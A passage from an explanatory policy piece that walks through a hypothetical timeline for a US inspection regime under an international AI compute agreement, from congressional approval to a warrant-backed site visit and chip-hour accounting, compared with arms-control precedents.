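Congress has to act first. If Trump submits the agreement as a treaty and every senator votes, he needs 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join the 56 Democrats. He could avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses to approve the agreement by simple majorities. Either way, he needs a statute with a warrant procedure, penalties and an exemption from export controls. Suppose Congress passes the statute by September 1, which is optimistic because it didn't pass the law implementing the chemical weapons treaty until 18 months after that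 treaty took effect.

The Commerce Department issues its rules on December 1, and the agreement takes effect the same day. Companies then have until March 30, 2028, to register their large data centers. This 120-day period comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. Meanwhile, officials hold a mock inspection in Texas and write a facility agreement with both companies. The facility agreement lists the rooms that hold the 10,000 chips and the records that inspectors may read, and it puts the developer's code and weights off limits.

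On April 3 the developer gives notice of a training run that will start on May 3 and last 29 days. On Wednesday, June 7, the joint body picks the Texas site at random and announces that a team will arrive on Monday morning, which gives the developer the same minimum notice that many chemical plants get.

The developer consents that afternoon. The data center company refuses, because it rents the neighboring rooms to a bank and a hospital and has promised to keep strangers away from them. The Commerce Department asks a federal judge for a warrant, and she grants it on Friday. The warrant covers the rooms in the facility agreement and the company's billing and network records since April 1. The team may look into the neighboring rooms only far enough to confirm that they contain no AI chips.

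On Monday the inspectors check a random sample of the chips against the register and then turn to the records. From April 1 to June 11, the 10,000 chips could have run for about 17.3 million chip-hours. The declared run used about 7 million, which leaves 10.3 million. A second run of the same size would also need about 7 million, so the inspectors must trace at least 3.4 million of the remaining chip-hours to other causes before they can rule out a second run at this site.

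Suppose the billing records show that other customers rented 2,000 of the chips whenever the developer was not training its model. That accounts for only about 2.1 million of the hours in question, and the developer says it used the rest to answer its own customers' questions. The inspectors ask for the network records, since a large training run would have moved far more data between the chips than answering questions would. The developer worries that these records will also reveal how it organizes its training, and asks the American escorts to let the team see only daily totals. If the totals are low enough, the inspectors can close the question. Otherwise, they leave it open in their report, as inspectors could at a missile plant when the host declined to open a box.

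On this schedule, the first visit would come a little more than 15 months after the signing. Soviet monitors reached Utah in less than seven months, but chemical inspectors did not visit an American company until seven years after countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes on a timescale of 6 to 24 months, so by the time the team reached Texas, developers might be able to train an equally capable model with far fewer operations. The American and Soviet governments changed the size limit at Magna in 1989 through a new agreement on procedures. An AI statute would need to let the Commerce Department lower the threshold in the same way, without another vote in Congress.
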